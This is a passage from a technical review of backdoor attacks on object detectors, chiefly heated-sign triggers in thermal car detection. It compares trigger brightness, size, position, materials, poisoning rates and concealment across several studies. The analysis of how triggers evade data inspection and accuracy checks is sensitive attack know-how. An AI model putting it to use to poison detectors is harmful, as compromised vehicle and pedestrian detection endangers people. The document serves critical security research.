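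Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to contrast, since a trigger closer to the middle of the brightness scale stands out less from the car behind it. This explanation is plausible because a mid-grey block on a mid-grey car is hard to see, so the poisoned set contains many cars that look ordinary but are labelled "person". These labels probably cause the same false alarms as an oversized circle does in the range-affecting attack.

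The trigger still succeeds on more than 97% of cars even though it is hard for the network to detect. Part of the reason could be how the success rate treats double reports. If the backdoored detector already labels a car as both "car" and "person" on the clean image, that car counts as correctly detected. Adding the trigger then appears to cause a success, even if nothing has changed. At a brightness of 128, where false "person" reports seem to be most common, this could raise the success rate by a few points. Counting the cars that each backdoored detector labels as people without any trigger would show whether it does.

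The sweep therefore gives little reason to think that a trigger must be hot. It has to differ visibly from the object it sits on, but cold works as well as heat. Strong contrast mainly helps an attacker avoid detection, because a low-contrast trigger also succeeds in the test but leaves the detector with noticeably worse scores.

Nobody appears to have repeated this sweep since 2024. The closest later study in the thermal band, *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025), attacks models that combine colour and thermal images to assign a class to every pixel. The task and the kind of trigger are both different, so its results can't confirm or correct the figures for heated objects.

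### A trigger at the wrong brightness

In the sweep, each detector was tested at the same trigger brightness it was trained on. A real sign's brightness would rarely match so closely, because of drift and rescaling. Yin and colleagues therefore trained six detectors, with triggers at pixel values of 0, 64, 128, 160, 192 and 255, and tested each one on all six brightnesses, giving 36 combinations, 30 of them mismatched. They present the success rates only in a figure and conclude briefly that an attacker can choose settings that carry over better.

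In their work on temperature switching, the researchers wanted an object-affecting trigger that worked only within a chosen brightness band, so that the same sign could be harmless at one temperature and active at another. Training only with triggers from that band did not achieve this, because triggers outside it still activated the backdoor more than half the time.

Triggers of the wrong brightness can still work because the training images don't establish that brightness matters. If every block in the poisoned images has a value between 192 and 255 and every car with a block is labelled "person", the rules "cars with a bright block are people" and "cars with any block are people" fit the data equally well. The detectors seem to have learned something between the two, since most triggers of the wrong brightness still worked but many did not.

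This partial tolerance helps an attacker who wants a dependable trigger, because a sign may still activate the backdoor after it has cooled by a few degrees or after the camera's rescaling has darkened it in the image. It also means the attacker can't reliably turn the backdoor off by changing the sign's temperature.

### Teaching the detector when not to react

To keep the backdoor from activating outside the chosen brightness band, Yin and colleagues added counterexample triggers. These are blocks with a brightness outside the band, placed on cars that keep their correct labels. Of the training images, 15% carried ordinary triggers and 5% carried counterexamples, so the total share of altered images was the same as in their default setting. A detector that labels every car with a block as a person now makes errors on the counterexamples, which raise its loss. It can reduce its loss on both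 groups only by responding to the block's brightness.

They divided the scale into the four equal bands given earlier and tested both misclassification and disappearance. The method worked well in the hottest band, 192 to 255, where a disappearance trigger hid 95.41% of cars. The detector's average precision on clean images was 78.3% for people and 81.7% for cars, only 0.8 points below the unaltered detector in each class.

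The two middle bands were the least selective. In the misclassification tests, triggers outside them still succeeded on 12.83% and 20.05% of cars. Both rates are much lower than the earlier rate of over half, but temperature does not control the backdoor very reliably if it still activates on one car in five when it should stay off.

A likely reason is that the network needs two cut-offs to recognise a trigger in a middle band, but only one for the top band. For the top band, it can accept anything brighter than about 192 counts. For the band from 64 to 127, it must reject blocks that are too dark as well as blocks that are too bright. Mistakes are easy near each cut-off, since a block at 127 and a block at 128 look almost identical but have opposite labels.

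To estimate the size of this effect roughly, suppose a detector cannot distinguish an unwanted trigger from a wanted one when the unwanted trigger's brightness is within 16 levels of the band's edge. Of the 192 brightness levels outside the band, 16 (about 8%) would activate the backdoor by mistake for an end band, and 32 (about 17%) would for a middle band. The 16-level margin is invented, but the resulting rate for a middle band falls between the two measured rates.

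Low contrast may add to the problem. In the sweep, blocks from the middle of the scale were harder to see against a car, so the network has weaker evidence of their exact brightness. The counterexamples for a middle band also have to cover two ranges, above and below the band, with the same number of images. The published results do not separate these causes.

In a real scene, the middle bands would have another disadvantage. By the fitted formula, the band from 128 to 191 is only about 3 °C wide, so a sign could leave it by warming or cooling slightly. On a camera that rescales each frame, a sign could stay in an end band over a wider range of temperatures, because anything at or above the warmest point of the scene appears white and anything at or below the coldest appears black. Both temperatures in the field tests fall in end bands.

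These tests also suggest that the trigger doesn't work merely by covering part of the car. A block with the wrong brightness covers just as much, but after the detector was trained with counterexamples, such a block worked on at most about a fifth of cars.

### Temperature and the radius of the attack

In the range-affecting attack, Yin and colleagues used the trigger's brightness to set how far the attack reached. They trained a detector with three pairings of brightness and radius. The labels changed for cars within 80 pixels of a black trigger (value 0) and within 160 pixels of a white one (value 255). The third pairing used an intermediate brightness and radius.

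The detector misclassified only 4% to 9% of cars outside the circle, which suggests that it used the trigger's brightness. If it had always applied the largest circle, a black trigger would also have made it relabel cars between 80 and 160 pixels away as people. That ring covers about a fifth of the image area outside the small circle, so if cars were spread evenly over the frame, roughly 20% of those outside would have been relabelled. This is a rough check because cars are not spread evenly in street images, but the highest reported rate is less than half of 20%.

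The result also means the affected area could change size without anyone touching the trigger. If something hotter than the trigger comes into view and the camera rescales the image, a white pole turns grey. A detector trained this way might then respond with a smaller circle, and cars near the edge of the old circle would get their correct labels back.

Yin and colleagues describe this as adjusting the attack range through temperature. The three pairings show that a detector can learn three separate settings, but not that the range varies smoothly between them. A trigger with a brightness between two trained values might produce a circle of intermediate size, or the detector might treat it as the trained trigger closest in brightness. Testing the same detector at brightnesses not used in training would show which happens.

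## Do the trigger's size and position matter?

In Yin and colleagues' digital tests, a heat trigger's size and position on the car had little effect on the attack's success rate. But both affected how much the backdoor damaged ordinary detection, and the smallest trigger damaged it so badly that no buyer would accept the detector. In all these tests, the trigger matched the one used in training. In experiments on visible-light detectors where the two differed, the success rate fell much more.

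"Size" can mean the trigger's size in training, the difference between its sizes in training and testing, or the apparent size of a real object, which shrinks as the camera moves away. A backdoor may be robust to one kind of size variation but not another, so the evidence for each must be considered separately.

### Small triggers and damaged detectors

The size ratio λ is the share of the bounding box's area that the grey block covers. The default is 0.04, which makes the block's sides one fifth as long as the box's. For a car with a box of 100 by 60 pixels, the block is 20 by 12 pixels. Yin and colleagues trained YOLOv5 detectors with object-affecting triggers of six sizes, from a quarter to four times the default area, always at the centre of the car. They again aimed to make the detector report cars as people.

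| Block's share of box area | Block's side as a share of box side | Attack success rate | Clean-accuracy change, people | Clean-accuracy change, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 40% | 97.98% | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 12% | 35% | 97.52% | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| 8% | 28% | 97.05% | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| 4% (default) | 20% | 97.87% | −5.6 | −3.4 |
| 2% | 14% | 97.85% | −17.5 | −8.2 |
| 1% | 10% | 98.09% | −36.0 | −19.6 |

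In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate varied by only about one percentage point across trigger sizes, and the smallest trigger had the highest rate. They write that a larger trigger makes the attack more effective but easier to see. The claim about effectiveness holds only if "effective" includes leaving normal detection intact. With the smallest trigger, the detector's average precision fell from 79.1% to 43.1% for people and from 82.5% to 62.9% for cars.

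The cause is probably the same as for low-contrast triggers. On a distant car with a box of 40 by 30 pixels, for example, the smallest block measures 4 by 3, which is twelve grey pixels in a grey image. The network can barely detect such a small mark, so the false labels cause false alarms on ordinary cars. Double reports may again inflate the success rate.

Liu and colleagues found something similar with a trigger that was faint instead of small. They added a weak pattern to the pixel values of photographs, whereas their other triggers replaced the pixels. The backdoor seemed to work almost anywhere in the image, but the detector correctly labelled only 40% to 60% of clean objects. A clean model and a model trained with an opaque patch both exceeded 90%. They attribute the low accuracy to the false labels, which dominate training when the network can't pick out the trigger and bias the network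 towards the target class in general.

An attack's success rate can reach 100% even when its trigger doesn't work. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2025) report a disappearance attack that scored 100% on vehicle images, although average precision for the target class was 78.57% both with and without the trigger. They warn that such scores can come from a detector that suppresses a class indiscriminately. The heat study's choice of denominator avoids this particular error.

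### A shorter pole

In the range-affecting attack, the trigger is a strip whose size doesn't scale with any car. Yin and colleagues kept the strip 6 pixels wide and varied its height, with a radius of 150 pixels.

| Strip height (pixels) | Attack success rate | Clean-accuracy change, people | Clean-accuracy change, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.55% | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| 80 | 96.65% | −0.9 | −0.9 |
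| 60 | 96.30% | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| 40 | 94.99% | −4.0 | −1.8 |
| 20 | 95.15% | −5.5 | −2.0 |
| 10 | 91.46% | −19.9 | −6.8 |

Here the success rate does fall as the strip gets shorter, but only by about five points for a tenfold cut in height. Clean accuracy again suffers more. Yin and colleagues attribute the weaker attack to the detector's grid, since a shorter strip occupies fewer cells. A simpler explanation fits equally well, namely that the shortest strip has only 60 pixels, which the network must detect to change its output for cars up to 150 pixels away.

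That may also be why success fell in this sweep and not in the other one. A single strip is the trigger for every car in the circle, so if the network misses it, all of those cars keep their labels. In the object-affecting tests, every car had its own block. A network that had learned the image-wide rule (label cars as people if the image contains any block) could miss several blocks and still respond to the rest.

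### Training at one size and testing at another

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a size mismatch on DETR, a transformer-based detector. They trained it on 640 × 640 pixel photographs with a 50-pixel-wide patch in the top-left corner, which was meant to make the detector label every object in the image as a person. They then varied the patch's width from 10 to 100 pixels, keeping it in the same corner.

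The opaque patch succeeded 87% of the time at the size used in training, about 70% at twice that width and below 10% at a fifth of it. When the pattern was added to the photograph's pixels instead of replacing them, it succeeded 76% of the time at the training size, about 30% at 100 pixels and about 20% at 10 pixels. Enlarging the opaque patch reduced its success less than shrinking it did, which is unsurprising because a small copy loses detail that a large copy keeps.

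The network in this experiment was never trained on small triggers, so the result does not establish that they are hard to learn. Raj and Arora separated the effect of a trigger's size from the effect of its absence from training. They attacked Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever objects a text prompt names. The attacker trains a small set of extra inputs and the pattern on the patch, without changing the detector's weights. The patch scales with the object, as in the heat study, but Raj and Arora give its size as a share of the box's side rather than its area.

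They tested three ways of preparing the detector for a patch with sides one tenth as long as the box's:

| Patch side in training | Patch side in the test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% throughout | 10% | 66% |
| 10% throughout | 10% | 75% |
| 20% at first, then 10% | 10% | 79% |

The mismatch caused a nine-point drop, which disappeared when training used the same patch size as the test. Starting training with a large patch and then shrinking it added another four points. Raj and Arora argue that a large patch gives the network a stronger signal to learn from early on. In these tests, which used images of vehicles, a patch with sides half as long as the box's succeeded on 90% of objects, and one with sides a twentieth as long succeeded on 75%.

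That smallest patch covers 0.25% of the box, a quarter of the area of the smallest grey block in the heat study. The detector still scored 63.3% mAP on clean images, against 64.9% with the default patch size, a drop of 1.6 points compared with 36 for the grey block. The images, detector and scoring all differ, but the patches probably account for much of the gap. Raj and Arora controlled the training and optimised a coloured pattern to be easy for the network to recognise, while a plain grey block can be recognised only by its outline and brightness. A small trigger need not greatly reduce a detector's accuracy if the network can still distinguish it from the rest of the scene.

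They also attacked a set of thermal images and succeeded on 92% of objects with the 10% patch. This did not test a heat trigger, because the patch was a learned pattern of pixel values, not measured temperatures. Yin and colleagues tested how well a backdoor works when the trigger's brightness or position differs from training, but they did not vary its size. It is therefore unknown how much a heat trigger's size relative to the car can differ from training before the backdoor stops working.

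### The same sign from farther away

For a flat object facing the camera, the width in the image is

width in pixels = f × real width / distance

where f is the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. Suppose f is 700 and the image measures 640 × 512 pixels, like the FLIR street images. A car seen from behind is 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. A sign on it measures 0.36 by 0.30 m, one fifth of the car in each direction.

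| Distance | Car's width (pixels) | Sign (pixels) | Sign's share of the image | Sign's share of the car's box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 126 | 25 × 21 | 0.16% | 4% |
| 20 m | 63 | 13 × 11 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 40 m | 32 | 6 × 5 | 0.01% | 4% |
| 80 m | 16 | 3 × 3 | 0.0025% | 4% |

As a car moves from 10 to 80 metres away, the sign's area in the image shrinks by a factor of 64, but its share of the car's box stays the same. Yin and colleagues therefore scale the block with each box. Street images contain cars at many distances, so the training set contains blocks of many pixel sizes. The DETR experiment had no such variety, so its sharp losses are a poor guide to how a scaled trigger would behave as a car drives away.

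Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, directly compared scaled and fixed-size triggers in visible light. They used a picture of a face as the trigger to make YOLOv5 miss people in ordinary photographs. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a trigger scaled to each person's box succeeded on 85.86% of people, compared with 20.35% for the fixed-size trigger of Chan and colleagues. The scaled trigger lowered clean accuracy slightly more, with an average precision for people of 74.1%, compared with 74.9% for the fixed-size trigger.

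Both detectors appear to have been tested on the same images, which contained scaled triggers. If so, the fixed-size trigger scored low because it didn't match the triggers in the test, and the low score doesn't mean that the backdoor failed to form. The comparison is still relevant to real scenes, where an object's apparent size varies. Tests of printed clothing at different distances examine this variation with real cameras.

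Viewing angle also changes the proportions. If the car in the example turns side-on, its box spans the car's 4.5 m length, and the same sign on its door covers only 1.6% of the box, even at the same distance. If the sign is turned 60 degrees away from the camera, it also appears half as wide. Scaling the block by a constant ratio reproduces the effect of distance well but leaves out these changes, which nobody has tested digitally with a heat trigger.

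Distance can also change the trigger's brightness. Yin and colleagues state that the camera's correction keeps the measured temperature of a point the same at any distance. This holds only where the sign fills the whole pixel. At the sign's edges, a pixel receives radiation from both the sign and the car, so its value falls between the two. If the sign has a value of 192 and the car 100, a pixel split evenly between them has a value of about 146. At 40 metres, the sign in the example is about 6 by 5 pixels, and roughly half of the pixels it touches are mixed. If a backdoor responds only to a narrow band of brightness, a distant sign might fall outside that band even though its temperature hasn't changed.

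### Where on the car the trigger sits

To test position, Yin and colleagues moved the default block in steps from the centre of the box towards its upper-left corner, measuring the distance in units of half the block's diagonal. The block's sides are one fifth of the box's, so the corner is five units from the centre, and at four units the block fits exactly into the corner. In a final setting, the block sits just above the box, aligned with its left edge.

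| Position of the block | Attack success rate | Clean-accuracy change, people | Clean-accuracy change, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the box (default) | 97.87% | −5.6 | −3.4 |
| One fifth of the way to the corner | 98.10% | −6.7 | −3.5 |
| Two fifths | 97.46% | −2.9 | −1.7 |
| Three fifths | 97.39% | −3.2 | −2.0 |
| Four fifths (in the corner) | 96.86% | −6.6 | −4.0 |
| Just outside the box | 96.99% | −11.3 | −5.2 |

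The success rates again vary by less than one and a half points. Yin and colleagues recommend a position about halfway to the corner, which makes sense for preserving clean accuracy. The two-fifths row is identical to their YOLOv5 result in the comparison of three detectors, so they probably used that position there. They don't explain why the middle of the line works best, and a gap of two or three points between neighbouring positions may be partly chance.

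Moving the block outside the box weakens the attack more, by 11.3 points for people, but the detector still learned to respond to the block. Since a block there covers no part of the car, this is further evidence that the attack doesn't depend on hiding the car. This setting is the closest of the six to the car-park test, in which the sign stood beside the cars.

Yin and colleagues also trained detectors with the trigger at one position and tested them with it at others. As with brightness, they give the success rates only in a figure, and they conclude that some settings carry over better than others. The test is still relevant to a parked car and a hand-placed sign, where an error of a few centimetres is likely.

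### Where in the picture the trigger sits

A trigger at a fixed spot on a car can still appear anywhere in the image. In the object-affecting attack, cars in different parts of the street images all had blocks, so the training data included the trigger in many positions. The range-affecting trigger stayed at one position in the image, so the DETR experiments with a single training position are mainly relevant to that attack.

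Liu and colleagues first trained small versions of DETR on VOC 2012, a public set of photographs. Each model was trained with a patch of a different size in the top-left corner, then tested with that patch at 144 grid positions spaced 50 pixels apart. Far from the trained position, a bigger patch made almost no difference. The average success rate over the whole image was 3.6% for a patch 10 pixels wide, 4.4% at 30 pixels and 4.1% at 40.

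Close to the corner, the average rose with patch size, from 12.8% at 10 pixels to 51.3% at 50. (The caption to these results gives the largest patch as 40 pixels.) Liu and colleagues conclude that larger triggers help slightly over short distances, but the spacing of the test positions weakens that conclusion, because much of the rise could come from moving the larger patches shorter distances. They tested 169 positions for each size, 5 pixels apart for the smallest patch and 2 pixels apart for the largest. On a 13-by-13 grid, the smallest patch moved up to 60 pixels in each direction, six times its width, while the largest moved at most 24 pixels and always overlapped its original position.

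In another test near the corner, a 50-pixel trigger averaged about 83% whether it moved in steps of 2, 3 or 4 pixels, so the backdoor evidently works without exact alignment. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 51.3% for the same size and region, though the trigger may have been inserted differently in the two tests.

DETR might be especially prone to this failure. A convolutional detector such as YOLO applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so a patch produces similar features wherever it lies. DETR's transformer receives the position of each part of the image along with its features, so it can more easily learn "a patch in the top-left corner" as the trigger. Liu and colleagues report the position tests only for DETR, so their results don't show whether YOLO is less prone to the failure.

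### Training on many sizes, places and views

*DETOUR* addresses this problem by varying the trigger during training. Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from many angles, then randomly chose a view, size and position, within set limits, for each poisoned image. They used a larger DETR and the COCO photographs, and assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process. The poisoning rate was 30% for misclassification and 70% for disappearance, both above the heat study's default of 20%.

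The table compares this method with a standard backdoor trained with the trigger in one place. For each, it gives the rate for a 50-pixel trigger in the top-left corner and the average rate over positions across the whole image.

| Effect of the trigger | Standard, corner | Standard, whole image | Varied training, corner | Varied training, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object becomes a chosen class | 85.23% | 4.45% | 84.72% | 82.60% |
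| Every object receives some other class | 84.77% | 7.25% | 83.05% | 79.07% |
| Objects of one class disappear | 99.55% | 9.72% | 99.78% | 99.41% |
| All objects disappear | 96.66% | 16.15% | 97.69% | 90.57% |
| False objects of a chosen class appear | 100.00% | 27.40% | 100.00% | 99.60% |
| False objects of any class appear | 100.00% | 58.25% | 99.74% | 96.85% |

Varied training raised success across the image from 20.54% to 91.35%, averaged over the six goals. Clean mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell modestly, by 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the standard backdoor. Liu and colleagues' claim that their method lowers clean accuracy less than earlier attacks holds only when the average for those attacks includes two methods that spread a pattern over the whole image.

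The success rates also rest on a more lenient criterion than those of the heat study. Under the paper's detailed definition, a misclassification attack succeeds on an image if at least one object receives the wrong class, so labelling one of ten cars as a person would be enough. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes the rate as a share of objects.

Within these limits, the evidence for robustness to position is strong, but the evidence for size is weak because the final tests used only 50 and 70 pixels. At 70 pixels, average success across the image was 87.35%, a small loss. But the standard backdoor also lost little at that size when the patch stayed in its trained place, with success falling from 94.37% to 90.25%. The serious failure in the earlier experiment came from shrinking the patch to 10 pixels, a size the final tests didn't include. They also didn't separate the contributions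 of varied sizes, places and views.

Liu and colleagues present the method as practical for real deployments but report no physical test. They photographed a real mug, then pasted its picture into stored images for both training and testing, so no camera recorded the mug and the attacked objects in the same scene.

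## Do the trigger's material and concealment matter?

In their abstract, Yin and colleagues list material and concealment among the factors they analysed, alongside temperature and size. But they report no success rate for any material, and they did not test whether anyone would notice the trigger. Most of the evidence on material and concealment comes from research on patches that fool thermal detectors without a backdoor, and on backdoors in systems that use other sensors.

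### Two sheets and a heater

Yin and colleagues considered using a sheet of insulating cotton, a sheet of transparent plastic or an electric heater as the trigger. They chose the heater because it gave better control over temperature. They add in their conference slides that each sheet has only one appearance in a thermal image, which ruled out both sheets because they wanted to switch the attack on and off.

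That is a reason to prefer a heater for switching, but it doesn't show that a heater is a more effective trigger. Their own brightness tests suggest that the sheets might work too, since blocks of every shade from black to white succeeded on more than 97% of cars. Either sheet would need to look reliably different from the car behind it, and nobody has tested whether it does.

### Colour patterns in a thermal image

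Yin and colleagues came closest to a measured comparison in a digital test. They attacked YOLOv5 on the FLIR thermal images, using both the heat trigger and the triggers that Chan and colleagues designed for visible-light detectors. The accuracy columns give the change in clean accuracy for people, then for cars.

| Attack | Colour pattern, success | Heat trigger, success | Colour pattern, clean accuracy | Heat trigger, clean accuracy |
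|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-affecting, misclassification | 29.72% | 97.09% | −1.5 / −1.8 | −0.1 / −0.9 |
| Range-affecting, misclassification | 12.65% | 97.44% | −23.6 / −51.0 | −0.9 / −0.9 |
| Object-affecting, disappearance | 45.35% | 98.54% | −1.3 / −0.9 | −0.5 / −5.0 |
| Range-affecting, disappearance | 1.47% | 95.66% | −2.8 / −54.5 | +0.6 / −0.6 |

The two range-affecting comparisons are unfair to the colour patterns. Yin and colleagues applied the colour method to every car in the image, following its original design, but gave the heat trigger a radius of 150 pixels. Their radius tests showed that a very wide range badly lowers clean accuracy even with a heat trigger, so much of the damage in the colour rows could come from the range. To separate the effect of range from that of trigger type, they would have had to test the colour pattern at 150 pixels or the heat trigger over the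 whole image.

The object-affecting comparisons are more informative, with gaps of 67 and 53 points. Yin and colleagues attribute these gaps to thermal images losing a colour pattern's fine texture. Trigger size may also have contributed, because the heat trigger is scaled to each object. Qian and colleagues found that, in visible light, Chan and colleagues' fixed-size trigger did far worse than a scaled one.

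The first row also makes the heat trigger's effect on clean accuracy look smaller than it was at the default brightness. Its figures are identical to those for the black trigger in the brightness tests, the setting that reduced accuracy for people the least. At the default brightness of 192, the heat trigger lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points for people and 3.4 for cars, more than the colour pattern did. The success rate would have been about the same at that brightness.

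The test compares patterns of pixel values, not materials. A real printed pattern might perform even worse than these figures indicate, since it could be nearly invisible in a thermal image.

### Materials that change a thermal image

Research on infrared adversarial patches covers a much wider range of materials. In *AdvDisplay*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared the materials in earlier patches with their own device, an array of thermoelectric coolers, which are small electrical units that heat or cool depending on the direction of the current. The table summarizes their comparison.

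| Material | How it changes the image | Control over brightness | Both warmer and colder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerogel, a light insulator | Holds back heat from the body behind it | Two levels | No |
| Warming and cooling pastes | Heat or cool the surface | Two levels | Yes |
| Small bulbs | Heat | No temperature feedback | No |
| Resistors | Heat | No temperature feedback | No |
| Low-emissivity films | Change how strongly the surface radiates | Three levels | Yes |
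| Thermoelectric coolers | Heat or cool the surface | Continuous, with feedback | Yes |

The heated sign is most like the resistors because it, too, can get warmer than the air but not colder. Li and colleagues consider having few brightness levels a weakness because it limits the patterns a patch can display. But a backdoor trigger needs only one recognisable shade, so two levels would be enough for most purposes.

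Li and colleagues also simulated several of these patches against a YOLOv5 person detector. The detector's average precision started at 100% because they used only people it already detected. It fell to 84.4% with bulbs, 64.1% with an aerogel pattern, 53.7% with warming and cooling pastes and 41.2% with their own array. An array displaying random temperatures gave 87.2%, so the bulbs did barely better than a random pattern. The patches also differed in pattern and layout, so the ranking doesn't reflect material alone.

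Insulation keeps a warm body from heating the outer surface, which then drifts towards air temperature. This suits clothing, and *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022) describes aerogel garments that hid a person from infrared detectors at several angles. A car that has been parked for hours may have no heat to block, so the same material could be almost invisible in infrared on its door but obvious on the hot bonnet of a car that has just arrived.

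Pastes and heaters, by contrast, need a supply of heat or cold. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *HOTCOLD Block*, hid people with plain blocks of warming and cooling paste, which look more like the heat study's grey blocks than most patches do. But Li and colleagues point out that such pastes can't hold their temperature for long. Their array uses sensors and a controller to keep its temperature steady, and a 9-by-9 grid needs a calculated 196 watts. It also needs insulation between the units to stop heat from spreading and blurring the pattern.

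### Is emissivity steadier than heat?

Changing a surface's emissivity changes how it looks to an infrared camera without a heat source. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) put aluminium film with an emissivity of about 0.1 on cars whose surface emissivity they put at about 0.8. The film was 0.08 mm thick and looked different to the camera even though it stayed at roughly the car's temperature. Chen and colleagues add that such materials keep sharper edges than heating elements do but offer only two or three levels.

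Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *MEC-Patch* that emissivity gives a more stable contrast than temperature control. They reason from the Stefan–Boltzmann law that if two materials warm up together, both emissions grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed.

The trouble is that a camera also receives reflected radiation, and low-emissivity surfaces reflect the most. For two materials at the same temperature in the same surroundings, the formula given earlier for an opaque surface yields

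difference in radiation = (ε₁ − ε₂) × (ideal emission at the surface's temperature − radiation arriving from the surroundings)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the emissivities. When the surroundings are as warm as the surface, the second bracket is zero and the two materials look the same.

For a car at 30 °C with the emissivities that Zhu and colleagues give, the paint would have an apparent temperature of about 22 °C and the film about −14 °C under an open sky that radiates like a surface at −20 °C. In a covered garage with walls at 28 °C, the paint would appear to be at 29.6 °C and the film at 28.2 °C. (Like the earlier example with metal plates, this calculation uses total radiation and ignores the limits of the camera's band.) A sticker that looks black under an open sky could therefore be very hard to see in the garage, and it would look brighter than the paint if the walls were warmer than the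 car.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge reflections but argue that a surface's own emission dominates in typical driving, when objects are warmer than their surroundings. That holds for paint, but in the open-sky example the film's own emission makes up less than a fifth of the radiation leaving it.

These experiments were all simulations, so they can't settle the question. Replacing the material model with brightness values fitted by rule of thumb cut the attack's success rate in infrared from 76.8% to 17.4% for YOLOv5 and from 78.4% to 15.8% for YOLOv11. The simulator calculates infrared brightness from emissivity and temperature alone, so it would not reproduce the garage.

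*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) notes that metal composites are also sensitive to the shape of the surface, which has led some researchers to use insulating materials instead. I expect emissivity-based triggers to be steadier outdoors and heaters to be steadier where the surroundings vary, but nobody has compared them as backdoor triggers.

### What patches can't reveal about triggers

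An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows why success rates for patches don't transfer to backdoors. They put aluminium stickers on two real Mercedes-Benz cars and tested whether an untampered Faster R-CNN could detect the cars. The detector missed them in 91.49% of cases when the stickers had optimised shapes, 6.21% when the shapes were random, and 0.66% when there were no stickers.

Both sets of stickers were made of the same material, so their shapes caused the difference in results. A backdoor trigger doesn't need a special shape, because the detector learns during training to link the trigger to the error. A random sticker that fails as a patch might therefore still work as a trigger.

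The 6.21% also suggests that a conspicuous mark on a car doesn't often make a thermal detector miss the car on its own. If that holds for other detectors and marks, few of the successes in a backdoor test would come from the trigger simply confusing the detector.

Patch research is a better guide to whether a camera can register a material, and for how long. Even so, distance affects a patterned patch and a plain trigger differently. Li and colleagues' array hid a volunteer from the detector in 96.1% of cases at 2 metres, but its success rate fell by 54.5 percentage points between 1 and 5 metres. They attribute the drop to their camera's low resolution (160 × 120 pixels), which blurred the pattern. A plain warm rectangle also looks smaller from farther away, but it has no inner detail to blur.

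### A measured comparison, but with a laser

Only one backdoor study compares real materials side by side. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors that find cars using LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures the reflections. They poisoned 15% of the training data with a simulated plate coated in titanium dioxide, a white pigment that scatters light in many directions. Then they recorded real plates on a real car.

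| Plate on the car | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide | 95.91% |
| Copper | 78.43% |
| Aluminium | 37.25% |
| Paper copy of the copper plate | 50.98% |
| Paper copy of the aluminium plate | 49.01% |
| Plain white paper copy | 46.05% |

Material clearly mattered here. Plates that looked alike differed by nearly 60 points, and the aluminium plate did worse than a paper copy of it. Chaturvedi and colleagues explain that polished metal reflects a laser strongly back to the sensor when the beam hits it head-on, but weakly at other angles.

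Part of the ranking may instead reflect how closely each plate matched the trigger in training, since the simulated plate had the properties of titanium dioxide. But a detector trained with random reflection strengths still reached 91.83% in a separate test, so an exact match may not be essential. The success rate in the main tests measures how much the detector's box around the car shrank, so it also has a different meaning from the success rate in the heat study.

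These figures don't show which material suits a thermal camera, because LiDAR supplies its own light and works at a wavelength of 905 nanometres, about a tenth of those a thermal camera records. But the experiment is a good model for one the heat study lacks. Yin and colleagues could have trained one detector and shown it a cotton sheet, a plastic sheet and a heated sign, all the same size.

### Hidden from whom?

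Researchers use "stealthy" and "concealed" for at least three different things, and a trigger can succeed at one and fail at another.

Passers-by can see a physical trigger in the scene. Yin and colleagues hide their heater behind a signboard chosen to suit the location, and note that people can't see its temperature change. Other triggers also rely on looking ordinary. Chaturvedi and colleagues disguised their plate as a "Baby on Board" sign, and Dunnett and colleagues cite studies that used a T-shirt and a basketball. Glowing bulbs are harder to disguise, and Li and colleagues criticise them for being easy to spot. This evidence doesn't show how often people would become suspicious. An unfamiliar sign next to a parked car might well attract attention even if nobody can see its heat.

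Someone inspecting the training data sees the thermal image, where the grey blocks and altered labels are visible. If 1% of images are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. At the default rate of 20%, a sample of ten has an 89% chance. The inspector still has to recognise the problem. A car labelled "person" looks wrong even when the trigger is too faint to see, but a missing label could look like an annotator's oversight.

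**A buyer who checks accuracy** sees only test scores. When Yin and colleagues describe stealthiness as a goal of their attack, they mean correct detection on clean images, and this is the only kind of concealment they measured. (Whether software designed to find backdoors would flag the model is a separate question.)

The last two kinds of concealment conflict for heat triggers. Those that are harder to see in the training images do more damage to clean accuracy, which makes them easier to catch in a test. Mid-grey blocks and very small ones are hard to spot, but they reduced clean accuracy the most. Black blocks and large ones, which anyone who looked at the images would notice, reduced it the least.

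### A trigger at a fifth of its strength

A study of a different kind of model suggests that a faint trigger can work almost as well as an opaque one if enough of the training data contains it. In *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked a network that uses a colour image and a thermal image of the same street to assign a class to every pixel. The trigger made the network assign the pixels of one chosen car to another class.

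Their trigger combines a small texture in the colour image with a black-and-white checkerboard in the thermal image. The attacker optimises both together against a clean model so that they already resemble the target class. The opaque version replaces the pixels beneath it, while the faint version appears at 10% of full strength in the colour image and 20% in the thermal image. The table gives success rates on two public datasets, FMB and MFNet.

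| Poisoning rate | Opaque, FMB | Faint, FMB | Opaque, MFNet | Faint, MFNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68.53% | 24.68% | 39.11% | 23.35% |
| 2% | 77.14% | 54.35% | 77.62% | 71.24% |
| 5% | 86.58% | 85.13% | 85.12% | 81.01% |
| 10% | 87.47% | 87.60% | 86.02% | 85.79% |

The success rate here is the share of the car's pixels given the wrong class, so it isn't comparable with the heat study's rate, which is a share of cars. With the opaque trigger, a clean model already assigned the target class to 8.96% of the pixels, which is unsurprising given how Jiao and colleagues designed the trigger.

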